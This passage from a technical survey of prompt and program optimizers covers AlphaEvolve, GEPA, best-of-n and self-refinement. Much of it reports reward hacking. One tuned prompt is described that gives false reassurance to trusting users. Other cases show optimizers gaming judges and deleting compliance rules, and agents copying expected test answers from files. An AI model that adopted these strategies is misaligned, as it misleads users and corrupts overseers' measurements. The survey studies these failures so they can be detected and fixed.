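In Zhou's system, DeepSeek-V4-Flash both rewrites the harness, with its reasoning mode on, and plays text-based games inside it, with reasoning off. The two jobs have separate histories, so anything learned while rewriting the harness can reach the model playing the game only through the harness itself. The model's progress rose by 39.3 points on BabyAI, a set of simple navigation tasks, but not at all on the much harder NetHack, which suggests that a harness can't make up for abilities the model lacks.

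A harness is a program, so it can carry over a search procedure as well as facts. On a set of programming problems, AFlow found workflows in which the model writes tests for its code and runs them. After optimization ends, the finished workflow still uses tests to check its answers each time someone uses it.

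## AlphaEvolve, and how optimizing during use differs from tuning beforehand

Most of the optimizers described so far finish their work before anyone uses the pipeline. AlphaEvolve, a coding system Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, often runs its search on the problem the user wants solved, and returns a solution instead of a better pipeline. Its loop resembles those of Promptbreeder and GEPA, but it evolves programs instead of prompts.

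### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch (Romera-Paredes et al., *Nature*, January 2024), evolves one short Python function. A language model writes new versions, a program scores them, and FunSearch includes some earlier versions in the prompt for the next one. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) lists the main differences between the two systems.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
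|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | One function, up to 10–20 lines of Python | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines in any language |
| Time to score a candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips at once |
| Model outputs needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Language models | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | The strongest available |
| Information in the prompt | Earlier solutions | Earlier solutions, their results and background material |
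| Metrics | One | One or several |

AlphaEvolve needs far fewer candidates, so it can use more computing time to score each one. Novikov and colleagues put the practical limit at roughly 100 hours per candidate.

1. The user supplies a complete program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. The first version can be crude, with functions that just return a constant.
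2. AlphaEvolve draws a parent program from its database, along with other earlier programs that might suggest ideas.
3. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background material, such as equations or research papers.
4. A language model replies with edits, each of which quotes a piece of the parent's code and gives a replacement.
5. The evaluator runs the edited program on easy or small tests first, and moves on to harder ones only if the results are promising.
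6. AlphaEvolve stores the new program in the database with its scores.

The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas quickly and Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce occasional better ones. It can also evolve some of the instructions in its own prompts, as Promptbreeder does.

The database must keep good programs that differ from one another. It borrows from two older methods, island models, which evolve several populations separately, and MAP-Elites, which sorts candidates into categories and keeps the best in each. The categories are based on traits such as program length and complexity, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). A short program can therefore survive even if a longer one scores higher, much as GEPA keeps a prompt that is best on only one example.

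Novikov and colleagues tested whether this memory helps by giving the model the same starting program every time. With the same computing budget, the results were clearly worse on both problems they tried. This shows that building on earlier programs helps, but, like OPRO's experiments, it leaves open whether the benefit comes from starting with a better program, from seeing past scores, or both.

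### A matrix algorithm with 48 multiplications

The ordinary way to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers that takes 48.

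The saving is small for one pair of matrices but grows when a program applies the method recursively, to blocks within blocks. Novikov and colleagues note that other methods used fewer than 49 multiplications but can't be applied recursively to larger matrices. Their claim to the first improvement in 56 years covers only recursive methods, and it excludes arithmetic with only the numbers 0 and 1, for which an earlier DeepMind system had found a method that uses 47 multiplications.

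AlphaEvolve found the 48-step method indirectly, by evolving a program that searches for such methods. The starting program was a standard numerical one. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and scored it on the lowest number of multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. It also rounded the entries of each solution to whole or half numbers, so that an approximate solution would not be counted as exact. The evolved programs set new records for 14 matrix sizes, but the best known result for 3×3 matrices stayed at 23 multiplications.

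Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 equal spheres so that they all touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record. For many of these problems, each evolved program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far. Early programs tended to be good at large improvements and later ones at fine adjustments. The goal of the search is the construction, so the programs are no longer needed once it ends.

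### A scheduling rule for data centres

Google's Borg system assigns computing jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of processor capacity while it still has free memory, that memory is wasted. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for ranking the machines that could take a job. Let $c$ be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and $m$ the fraction of its free memory. The rule is

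$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right).$$

Suppose a job would take half of the free processor capacity and half of the free memory on machine A. The score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. On machine B, it would take 90% of the free processor capacity and 30% of the free memory, which gives about −4.5. Borg would place the job on A, because the job would leave B with plenty of free memory but almost no free processor capacity.

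During the search, a simulator scored the rules on past workloads. Google then tested the highest-scoring rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and installed it across its data centres. By Google's own measurements, the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google had used it for over a year when Google DeepMind published its announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

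The matrix search was inference-time optimization, since AlphaEvolve worked on the actual problem until it had an answer. The scheduling search was offline tuning because it produced a fixed rule that now handles jobs submitted after the search ended. The same optimizer can do either, depending on whether the user wants one solution or a procedure for future cases.

### AlphaEvolve in 2026

In July 2026, the Chinese technology site IT168 reported that AlphaEvolve had become generally available to Google Cloud customers, who pay based on the size of the task and the length of the search (钟, 2026, *谷歌 AlphaEvolve 正式上线*). Google Cloud asks customers to supply working code and metrics for what they want to improve (*Overview of AlphaEvolve*).

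The Ramsey number $R(r, s)$ is the smallest number of guests that guarantees a party will include either $r$ people who all know each other or $s$ people who are all strangers. According to Znews' *Google gây sốc*, a Vietnamese news report, AlphaEvolve has also raised the known lower bounds for five Ramsey numbers by one each. The bound for $R(3, 13)$, for instance, went from 60 to 61. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source program that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

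The evaluator still takes human work. Google DeepMind reported in its 2025 announcement that most of its mathematical experiments took a few hours to set up. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering the unstated constraints and the rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. Learning what the metric has left out probably takes much longer than setting up a first experiment.

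An incomplete metric can greatly overstate progress. In an earlier study included in *SpecBench* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues examined coding agents that repeatedly revise a program to raise its score. On KernelBench, a set of tasks about speeding up code for graphics chips, 73.8% of the optimizations improved the score without improving performance on the real task. On ALE-Bench, which covers algorithm design, the figure was 46.8%. AlphaEvolve was not one of these agents, but it works in a similar loop.

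One remedy is a stricter checker. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) combines teams of agents with formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof that a program meets its specification. This can rule out incorrect programs, but it can't show that the specification covers everything the user cares about.

### GEPA searches for kernels

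GEPA normally tunes prompts for future inputs, but Agrawal and colleagues also used it to solve a fixed list of problems. Each problem was to write a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation efficiently on a particular chip. They put every problem into both the feedback set and the Pareto set. Overfitting was acceptable because the training problems were the ones to solve. A lesson from one kernel's failure could also help with the others, since it went into a shared prompt.

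The first test used an AMD neural processing unit (NPU). GPT-4o wrote each kernel and revised it up to 10 times in response to compiler errors and performance measurements. The score was vector utilization, a measure of how fully a kernel uses the part of the chip that processes many numbers at once.

| Method, all with GPT-4o | Mean vector utilization |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 revisions | 4.25% |
| The same, with passages from technical manuals | 16.33% |
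| The same, with manuals and MIPROv2 | 19.03% |
| GEPA search | 30.52% |
| One prompt from the GEPA search | 26.85% |

The search strategy accounts for only part of the jump from 4.25% to 30.52%. GEPA's feedback function used compiler errors to look up relevant passages in the manuals, so the prompts could include expertise that the first method lacked. The 16.33% and 19.03% results are fairer comparisons. GEPA also ran the kernel-writing agent with many prompts, which gave it more chances to find a good kernel.

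The last row is more surprising, because a single prompt kept about 86% of the improvement even with no manual lookups during use. GEPA had apparently extracted general advice about the chip as well as individual solutions. But Agrawal and colleagues tested the prompt on the same kernels they had used to find it, so the result doesn't show how well the prompt would work on new ones.

A second test used 35 KernelBench tasks for an Nvidia chip. As the search budget grew, the share of kernels that ran faster than the standard PyTorch version rose from nearly zero to more than 20%. Agrawal and colleagues call both sets of results early.

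### Tuning beforehand and searching during use

The same loop has different costs and risks depending on when it runs.

| | Offline tuning | Inference-time optimization |
|---|---|---|
| When the optimizer consults the scorer | Before use | While solving each problem |
| What persists | A prompt, program or set of weights | The solution, and usually nothing that helps with the next problem |
| What generalization means | The tuned pipeline works on new inputs | The score reflects real quality on this problem |
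| Cost per problem | One ordinary run, plus a share of the tuning cost | A new search each time |
| How a scorer flaw spreads | One bad instruction can affect every later answer | Each search can find the flaw again |

The first difference limits which scorers a developer can use. Exact match works for offline tuning because the training questions come with reference answers. Because a new question has no reference answer, a search during use needs a scorer that can judge answers without one, such as a compiler, a set of tests, a proof checker or another language model.

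Inference-time optimization still runs the scorer during use, so replacing the scorer changes the next answer without retuning a pipeline. This makes a flawed scorer easier to fix, but only if somebody notices the flaw.

Generalization also means something different when optimizing during use. The 48-step matrix method needs no test set, because anyone can check that it multiplies matrices correctly. But a program that passes a few visible tests may fail others, so the experiment in which TextGrad revised single programs used LeetCode's withheld tests for the final result.

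Whether tuning beforehand takes less compute than searching during use depends on how often someone will use the result. GEPA's budget for tuning the HotpotQA pipeline was 6,871 rollouts. If a developer instead ran the untuned pipeline 100 times on each question and kept the best answer, the 99 extra runs per question would exceed that budget by the 70th question. This comparison leaves out the proposer's calls and the extra compute for longer prompts. A long search makes more sense for a matrix algorithm, which people can use indefinitely once it is found.

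According to Wahi, a misleading explanation from one round of refinement may affect one answer, while a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of answers. But the shared prompt is easier to inspect and roll back. A developer who searches separately on thousands of problems has no single piece of text to check, and the search may exploit flaws in the scorer on many of those problems.

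### Best-of-n selection

The simplest form of inference-time optimization is best-of-$n$. The model generates $n$ answers to the same question, a scorer rates them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one, without changing the model or its prompt.

Best-of-$n$ does change which answers come out. The usual measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how many times more likely the returned answers have become. Natural logarithms give the result in nats. Wahi quotes a bound from Beirami and colleagues (2025):

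$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_0) \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model's ordinary distribution of answers and $\pi_n$ the distribution after selection.

The formula is easiest to derive when no two answers tie. We can then rank all possible answers on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on it. The position $u$ of the best of $n$ random answers has density $n u^{n-1}$. The divergence is therefore the average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$, or $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. Since $\mathbb{E}[\log u] = -1/n$, this gives the expression above. Ties can only reduce the divergence.

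At $n = 100$, the bound is 4.61 − 0.99 ≈ 3.6 nats. That sounds modest, and it grows slowly, but a small divergence can still include a large increase in one kind of bad answer. Suppose 1% of the model's answers exploit a flaw in the scorer and get a higher score than any honest answer. The chance that at least one of 100 samples does so is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63,$$

and the system returns such an answer whenever it has one.

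| Samples | Bound on divergence | Chance of returning an exploit that makes up 1% of answers | The same, for 0.01% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 nats | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1.4 nats | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 3.6 nats | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | more than 99.9% | 10% |

On 1,000 questions, best-of-100 would return about 630 exploits, although no prompt contains an instruction to cheat. This assumes that no honest answer gets the top score. If 20% of the answers were honest and got the top score, random tie-breaking would return an exploit only about 5% of the time. Best-of-$n$ is therefore most vulnerable on hard problems, where honest answers rarely get the top score and where people are also most likely to want many samples.

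Drawing more samples can improve results at first and then make them worse. Wahi gives an artificial example with five possible answers. The scorer ranks the first three sensibly but gives its highest scores to two rare, low-quality answers. The figures below follow from his probabilities.

| Samples | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
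| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Selection mostly finds the best answer with eight samples, but with 100 it usually finds one of the two overrated answers, and the true quality is slightly lower than with no selection. The score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score could not tell when to stop. When Wahi moved the flaw to the most common answer, quality fell from the start.

Khalaf and colleagues (2025) analyzed such curves for inference-time methods in general. As Wahi summarizes their findings, true quality can rise steadily with more optimization, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the scorer's errors relate to the answers that selection favours. A flawed scorer does no damage if it adds the same bonus to every answer, because the ranking stays correct. Khalaf and colleagues also developed a way to choose how strongly to optimize,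 but it requires a second, independent measure of quality, so a developer with only the flawed scorer can't use it to find the peak.

### When a model revises its work for a judge

Best-of-$n$ draws its samples independently. In iterative self-refinement, a model revises one answer several times in response to criticism and scores, often from another copy of itself. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such a judge's scores remain trustworthy.

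The experiments started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of a model, the judge, gave written feedback and scores from 1 to 10 for grammar and punctuation, depth, detail, style and overall quality. Another copy, the author, rewrote the essay. Both had the same rubric, and they repeated the exchange five times. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long since superseded.

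Pan and colleagues also hired 23 human annotators with a background in the humanities. Three of them graded each essay by the same rubric, without knowing its history. No annotator saw two essays from the same series of revisions. Another copy of the model, the offline judge, also graded the essays without seeing the earlier exchange.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. After the revisions, the judge's scores were much higher than the human ones, and the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. Human scores for depth, detail and style stopped improving after one round or fell towards the end. With GPT-4, the judge also gave inflated scores, but the human scores rose in the later rounds, so the gap was less serious.

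Pan and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking because it happened within a conversation, without any change to the model's weights. They suggest that the author and judge, as copies of one model, share blind spots, so the author's revisions drift towards essays that both overrate. This explanation is incomplete, because the offline judge was the same model and graded the same essays, yet its scores stayed close to the human ones. If the essays had only exploited a fixed blind spot in GPT-3.5, the offline judge should have overrated them too. Much of the inflation must have come from the other judge's exposure to the earlier exchange.

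Pan and colleagues found further support for this by varying whether the author and the judge each saw one or three earlier rounds, which gave four combinations and 92 series of revisions for each model. With GPT-3.5, the gap between the judge's scores and the human graders' scores was clear when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When one role saw more than the other, the gap was not statistically significant. A simple precaution is therefore to have a judge that cannot see the conversation grade the final version, although this would not catch errors that the model makes in any context.

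Self-refinement can also raise the intended score while worsening something the score leaves out. Pan and colleagues describe a 2024 study, by another group whose first author is also named Pan, in which a model repeatedly revised tweets to make them more engaging. The tweets became more engaging, as judged by simulated readers, but also more toxic. Even a perfect measure of engagement would not have prevented this, because the score did not include toxicity.

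## What a prompt optimizer writes when the metric can be exploited

A prompt optimizer writes what it learns into the prompt, whereas reinforcement learning stores it in the model's weights, which nobody can read directly. If a flaw in the metric rewards cheating, the tuned prompt should therefore contain instructions for cheating in ordinary English. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested this idea with GEPA in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*.

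Researchers were looking for a better way to detect reward hacking. Developers often search for it in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. But some models write no reasoning, and a model can make a quick decision without explaining it. Each chain of thought also covers only one input, so a developer can't rule out strange behaviour on rare inputs. A tuned prompt applies to every input, and the developer can edit it.

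### Three metrics with deliberate flaws

Biddulph and Carroll built three settings in which GEPA raises a flawed metric, the proxy reward. They separately measure the true reward, which is what they want.

Hinted MMLU uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. Half of the questions include a hint that points to a wrong answer. The metric rewards following the hint when there is one and answering correctly otherwise. Suppose an executor normally gets 80% of the questions right. If it ignores the hints, it scores about 40%, because it earns credit only on the half without hints. If it follows every hint, its score rises to 90%, while its true accuracy falls from 80% to 40%.

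In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users ask about incorrect or speculative ideas. The executor receives "memories" of each user's past conversations, which show whether the user acted on AI advice without checking it. The metric rewards agreeing with trusting users and correcting skeptical ones. The setting imitates how training on user feedback can teach a model to tell people what they want to hear.

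In Word Chain, the executor links words through common phrases, such as ROCK to ROLL to DICE ("rock and roll", "roll the dice"), and then criticizes its chain. A language model grades the chain after reading the criticism. An honest remark about a weak link can lead the grader to reject it, so the metric rewards confident claims that the work is correct.

### One tuned prompt, part by part

GEPA's prompt for Targeted Sycophancy shows what such text looks like.

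| Part of the prompt | Instruction to the executor | Mentions the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Reach "Expert" performance and "maximize reward" with commentary that depends on the user's history | Yes |
| Sorting users | Check the memories for whether the user consults professionals or follows advice without review | No |
| Answer for a skeptic | Treat the suspicion as a delusion, a stress reaction or an error, and recommend something like therapy | No |
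| Answer for a believer | Treat the suspicion as "objectively true", and recommend something like encryption or shielding | No |
| Style | Use short paragraphs, heavy bold type and technical jargon | No |
| Samples | Imitate one sample answer for each kind of user | No |

In the samples, a skeptic who thinks tiles are tracking them is told that there is no scientific evidence for this, while a believer is told that industrial surveillance is a documented reality and is advised to use signal-blocking pouches.

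The phrase "maximize reward" doesn't explain how to do so, and the executor never sees the metric, so it would have to guess what earns a reward. The sorting procedure doesn't mention the score, but following it raises the score anyway. An executor could follow it without knowing that a metric exists, and the trusting user would get the same false reassurance.

Biddulph and Carroll also developed a method for removing the parts of a prompt that don't contribute to the reward. The shortened version of this prompt drops the opening sentence and begins with the step that sorts users. The executor apparently needed the procedure but not the stated aim. This evidence comes from one prompt in one setting and concerns only the score on these tasks. It doesn't show whether a phrase like "maximize reward" could give an executor a goal in new situations.

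The prompt doesn't describe the believer's answer as a lie either. It calls the sorting step "Determine the Reality", as if the facts depended on who was asking. A person reading the prompt would still spot the problem at once, but a search for words such as "deceive" or "exploit" wouldn't find it.

### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Biddulph and Carroll compared GEPA's prompts with models trained by reinforcement learning on the same metrics, over a range of hacking rates. They checked whether the prompts described the exploit and whether the trained models' chains of thought mentioned it. Prompts that caused frequent hacking described the exploit in a significant majority of cases. In all three settings, the chains of thought of trained models that hacked at similar rates mentioned it less consistently. In Targeted Sycophancy, these chains of thought only sometimes mentioned that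 the model didn't believe the user's idea, and very rarely mentioned the user's level of trust.

The comparison with chain of thought favours prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose settings in which a model can hack the reward without written reasoning. They note that reward hacking in programming tasks usually shows up in the reasoning, since it takes planning. The results are good evidence that a tuned prompt can reveal an exploit when the chain of thought doesn't, but weaker evidence that prompts are more revealing in general.

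In two of the three settings, no tuned prompt matched the reward that reinforcement learning reached, possibly because some strategies are hard to put into words. Biddulph and Carroll partly closed the gap by showing GEPA's proposer sample answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning, which helped even when the samples left out that model's reasoning. This gives developers a way to describe in English some of what a model has learned. In Targeted Sycophancy, for example, the tuned prompts often advised sending skeptical users to mental health professionals, and the reward function for those users did include a criterion for suggesting that they talk to a human.

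Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, also found that reinforcement learning was better at finding exploits when all the methods had the same number of rollouts. They built 72 simulated environments governed by written rules, including 32 drawn from real regulations with loopholes that institutions later closed. They removed the fixes, asked Qwen3-30B-A3B for high-scoring strategies without mentioning loopholes, and checked whether it rediscovered the old ones.

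| Method | Known loopholes found by the first strategy | Known loopholes found in total | Strategies that matched a known loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 44.4% | 61.3% | 90.9% |
| Best-of-n | 33.8% | 53.8% | 84.3% |
| EvoPrompt | 43.4% | 53.4% | 78.7% |
| Repeated prompting with a list of loopholes already closed | 31.9% | 42.8% | 79.3% |

At first, EvoPrompt found loopholes about as well as reinforcement learning, but it found fewer as the search went on. Methods that did not change the model's weights still found most of the loopholes that reinforcement learning found. Liu and colleagues' opening example, in which reinforcement learning scored about 25 times as high as repeated prompting, comes from a single environment about social media engagement. Wahi warns against treating it as a general measure of how much more hacking reinforcement learning produces. The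 study also scored strategies, not the wording of tuned prompts, so it shows how readily each method finds an exploit but not how openly a prompt would describe it.

### Why prompts are not always safer than weights

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi compares three ways of raising a score: changing a model's weights, selecting among its answers, and rewriting its prompt. Let $g(\pi)$ be the average score of a system $\pi$ minus its average true quality. If the metric's error on any answer lies within a range of width $M$, then

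$$|g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)| \le M\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}{2}},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original system and the divergence measures how much the answers have changed. A small change in behaviour therefore can't inflate the score much.

Reinforcement learning can include a penalty on this divergence, and best-of-$n$ has a known limit on it for a fixed number of samples. Prompt optimizers usually limit the length of the prompt or the number of edits. Neither limits the divergence, since one new line can change every answer and a page of additions may change almost none. The bound is also loose. If scores and true quality both run from 0 to 1, $M$ can be as large as 2. At 3.6 nats, the limit for best-of-100, the bound is about 2.7, but the gap can change by at most 2.

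A small change in behaviour can be more dangerous than a large one. Wahi imagines three equally likely answers. All are worthless, but the metric wrongly gives the second a full point. Raising the probability of the first answer to 70% changes behaviour a lot, but lowers the probability of the overrated answer to 15%. Raising the probability of the second answer from 33% to 40% inflates the score more, although the divergence from the original behaviour is only about a twentieth as large.

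Wahi's example with five possible answers shows the same for a restricted method that stands in for prompt tuning. When the metric overrated rare answers, the restriction kept the method from relying on them completely, and true quality rose from 0.31 to 0.60. When the metric overrated the most common answer, true quality fell to 0.04. Real prompts may not behave like this mathematical stand-in, but the example shows that a limited method can still exploit a flaw close to the model's usual behaviour. Wahi concludes that the three cannot be ranked by safety in general. A prompt has the advantage that a person can read it, but even a readable edit can have effects that are hard to predict.

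### Removing the exploiting instructions

Because the exploit is written in the prompt, a developer can try to delete it. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model remove the descriptions of hacking from the tuned prompts and keep everything else, a step they call sanitization. The proxy reward generally fell, the true reward rose, and the executor hacked less often. Some of the useful advice in the original prompts survived.

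For the shortened Targeted Sycophancy prompt, sanitization removed the instructions for sorting users and the answers for believers. It left the advice to point out the lack of scientific evidence, cite psychology and stress, and recommend something like therapy, so every user now gets the answer meant for skeptics. That is better for users with mistaken beliefs but could be bad advice for someone with a justified worry, a case this setting was not designed to test.

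Sanitization sometimes left behind text that still caused hacking, though less than before. Biddulph and Carroll give three examples:

- Sample answers can demonstrate an exploit without explaining it.
- Some hints in the multiple-choice setting took the form of a fake Python script that appeared to grade the answer. Telling the executor that it was "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often.
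- In Targeted Sycophancy, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the executor support users' beliefs with pseudoscience.

The second example mentions grading but doesn't tell the executor to copy anything, and the third doesn't mention a score. Deleting every mention of rewards and graders would have removed the second example but not the third, so a developer also has to test how the executor behaves under the edited prompt.

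Biddulph and Carroll think a person could catch most such leftovers, since each search produces only one prompt to read. That seems reasonable for a prompt of a page or two, but a pipeline with many modules would take longer to check. They never saw GEPA write a completely unreadable prompt. Optimizers that use gradients can produce random-looking strings that change a model's behaviour, but Biddulph and Carroll don't expect a language-model proposer to do this unless someone trains it to.

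### Exploits in ordinary tuning

Prompts can also exploit metrics with unintended flaws. *PrefPO* uses the term "prompt hacking" for prompts that game the evaluation criteria in undesirable ways. Its optimizer has one language model compare the outputs of two prompts and another revise the losing prompt. The paper tested optimizers on 148 requests with constraints that a program can check, chosen because GPT-4o had failed each at least once in 20 attempts. Each optimizer rewrote each request separately, and GPT-4.1 then judged whether the new version was a hack.

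| Version of the request | Flagged as prompt hacking | Average length compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.8% | 1 |
| PrefPO, told to make minimal changes | 31% | 2.2 times |
| PrefPO | 37.2% | 4.7 times |
| TextGrad | 85.8% | 14.7 times |

In one case, TextGrad changed a request for at least 50 sentences to exactly 65. In other cases, an optimizer banned words that the original request had allowed. These changes raise the pass rate, although the new prompts don't mention it. They are milder than the exploits in Biddulph and Carroll's settings, because an answer with 65 sentences still does what the user asked. But they do harm by giving the executor less freedom to write a good answer, and the checking program doesn't measure that harm.

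The judge flagged 12.8% of the original requests, before any optimization, so the absolute rates are unreliable. The paper puts more weight on the differences between rates. It explains them by saying that comparing two outputs encourages more cautious edits, and that revising only the losing prompt gives hacks fewer chances to build up. Prompt length could also contribute, since a much longer prompt has more room for extra restrictions. TextGrad gained little from these restrictions. It passed all 20 attempts on 84.5% of requests, compared with 82.4% for PrefPO, a difference well within the margin of error.

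An optimizer can also write details of the test into the prompt. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) used GEPA to tune an agent's prompt on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, then to 195 after a second phase. It named particular tasks and gave lessons for them, with exact file paths and error messages. For a statistics task, it quoted phrases that the checking program looks for in the output, such as "SAMPLING FOR MODEL". These phrases normally appear when the statistics software runs, so the agent could produce them by doing the task properly or just by printing them. Either way, the lesson is of little use for other tasks.

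In the earlier defect-report example, a judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0% with no gain in precision. The example comes from a production system for reviewing contracts and code, described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026). The optimizer edited the prompt to have the executor wrap every explanation in a standard preamble full of the judge's preferred terms. It found the judge's preference through the score, since nothing in its instructions had pointed to it.

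These figures are Wahi's own, from single runs on small test suites. Among sets of up to 100 cases, only a set of exactly 65 could produce both percentages, and none of Wahi's suites is that size. The two scores therefore probably cover different cases, which makes the true size of the jump uncertain. The result is still a clear example of how an optimizer can adapt a prompt to a judge.

In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) told TextGrad's proposer to improve helpfulness but gave it corrupted scores that rewarded harmful answers. The tuned prompts followed the scores instead of the stated aim, and the rate of harmful answers rose by as much as 48 percentage points. The worst prompt explicitly instructed the executor to ignore safety rules. Harmful requests alone did not have this effect when the scores accurately measured helpfulness, because the proposer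 responded by adding safety instructions. But harmful answers did become more common when the researchers used an untampered score that measured correctness and left out safety.

### Exploits that are not in the prompt

An optimizer doesn't need to write an exploit into the prompt if the executor already uses it, so a prompt with no trace of hacking is reassuring only if the executor didn't hack before tuning. In an early version of Word Chain, the instructions asked the executor to judge each phrase "with a ruthlessly critical eye". Even before tuning, the executor often wrote no criticism, which helped its score, so GEPA didn't need to add this exploit to the prompt. Biddulph and Carroll fixed the setting by asking for as many objections as possible to each phrase.

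An optimizer can also exploit a metric by deleting instructions. In Wahi's production system, a data error had labelled an agreement as compliant even though it lacked its mandatory tax clauses. The executor correctly flagged the missing clauses, and the metric counted this as a mistake. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the prompt. Every remaining instruction could be sensible, so a reader would have to compare the prompt with an earlier version to notice the deletion.

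In another of Wahi's cases, the flaw was in the scoring code. The optimizer was tuning the prompt of a judge that rated software from 1 to 5, and it replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then produced text that the scoring program couldn't read, so the program silently recorded every rating as a 3. Because a constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the judge's real scores were, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the optimizer selected the broken prompt. Someone reading that prompt could see that it was broken, but not why it had scored better.

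In Wahi's most serious case, some agents with file access during testing found saved results that contained the expected answers. They copied these answers and passed all 47 cases in a contract suite, compared with a pass rate of 68.1% without file access. The copying didn't depend on a tuned instruction. Wahi discovered it because one reference answer mistakenly treated an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest review of the contract would have reported.

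## What tuning improves and where the gains stop

The seven systems differ in what they change and what information their proposers receive. In this table, MIPROv2 represents DSPy, and "run time" means using the finished result on a new input.

| System | What it changes | What the proposer sees | How it selects candidates | What remains after tuning | Scorer present at run time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
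| OPRO | One instruction | Up to 20 earlier instructions with their scores, and three examples | Keeps the 20 with the highest training accuracy | One instruction | No |
| Promptbreeder | Task prompts, mutation prompts and demonstrations | An old prompt and a mutation prompt, usually without scores | Tournaments between two units | Two task prompts, sometimes with demonstrations | No |
| DSPy (MIPROv2) | Instructions and demonstrations for every module | Summaries of the data and program, demonstrations and a tip | A statistical model picks combinations to test, and validation scores decide | Prompts with demonstrations | No |
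| TextGrad | Prompts, or one solution | Written criticism of each piece of text | Keeps a new prompt if it does better on validation data | A prompt, or the revised solution | Only when it revises a solution |
| GEPA | Instructions for every module | Records of a few runs, with scores and comments | A test on three examples, then the Pareto rule | Instructions | Only when it searches for solutions, such as kernels |
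| Meta-Harness | The code around the model, including prompts | Code, scores and full records for all earlier harnesses | The proposer decides what to build on, and search scores decide what to return | A program | No, though the program may run its own tests |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs | Earlier programs, their scores and background material | A database that keeps varied, high-scoring programs | A solution, or a rule for future cases | Yes during a search for a solution, no for a fixed rule |

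The differences in selection and feedback may matter less than the table suggests. *Simplicity Goes Far* compares GEPA with a much simpler loop called DCPS, which shows a model a few random training examples, asks for a prompt, scores it on validation data and keeps the best one so far. The model writing the prompts sees no scores or mistakes. With GPT-4.1 Mini, DCPS matched GEPA's average accuracy on the six benchmarks Agrawal and colleagues used, with 1,761 rollouts per task instead of 3,936. GEPA led by 6 points on HotpotQA, while DCPS did better on following instructions and protecting private data. The tie comes from a single random seed, but it suggests that writing many prompts and keeping the best accounts for much of these optimizers' gains.

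### Reliability and coverage

A higher score can mean that a system succeeds more often on tasks it already solved some of the time, or that it solves tasks it never solved before. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, call the two effects elicitation and expansion. To tell them apart, they use pass@$k$, the expected share of tasks that a system solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the system makes $n$ attempts at a task and succeeds $c$ times, the estimate for that task is

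$$1 - \frac{n-c}{n}\cdot\frac{n-c-1}{n-1}\cdots\frac{n-c-k+1}{n-k+1},$$

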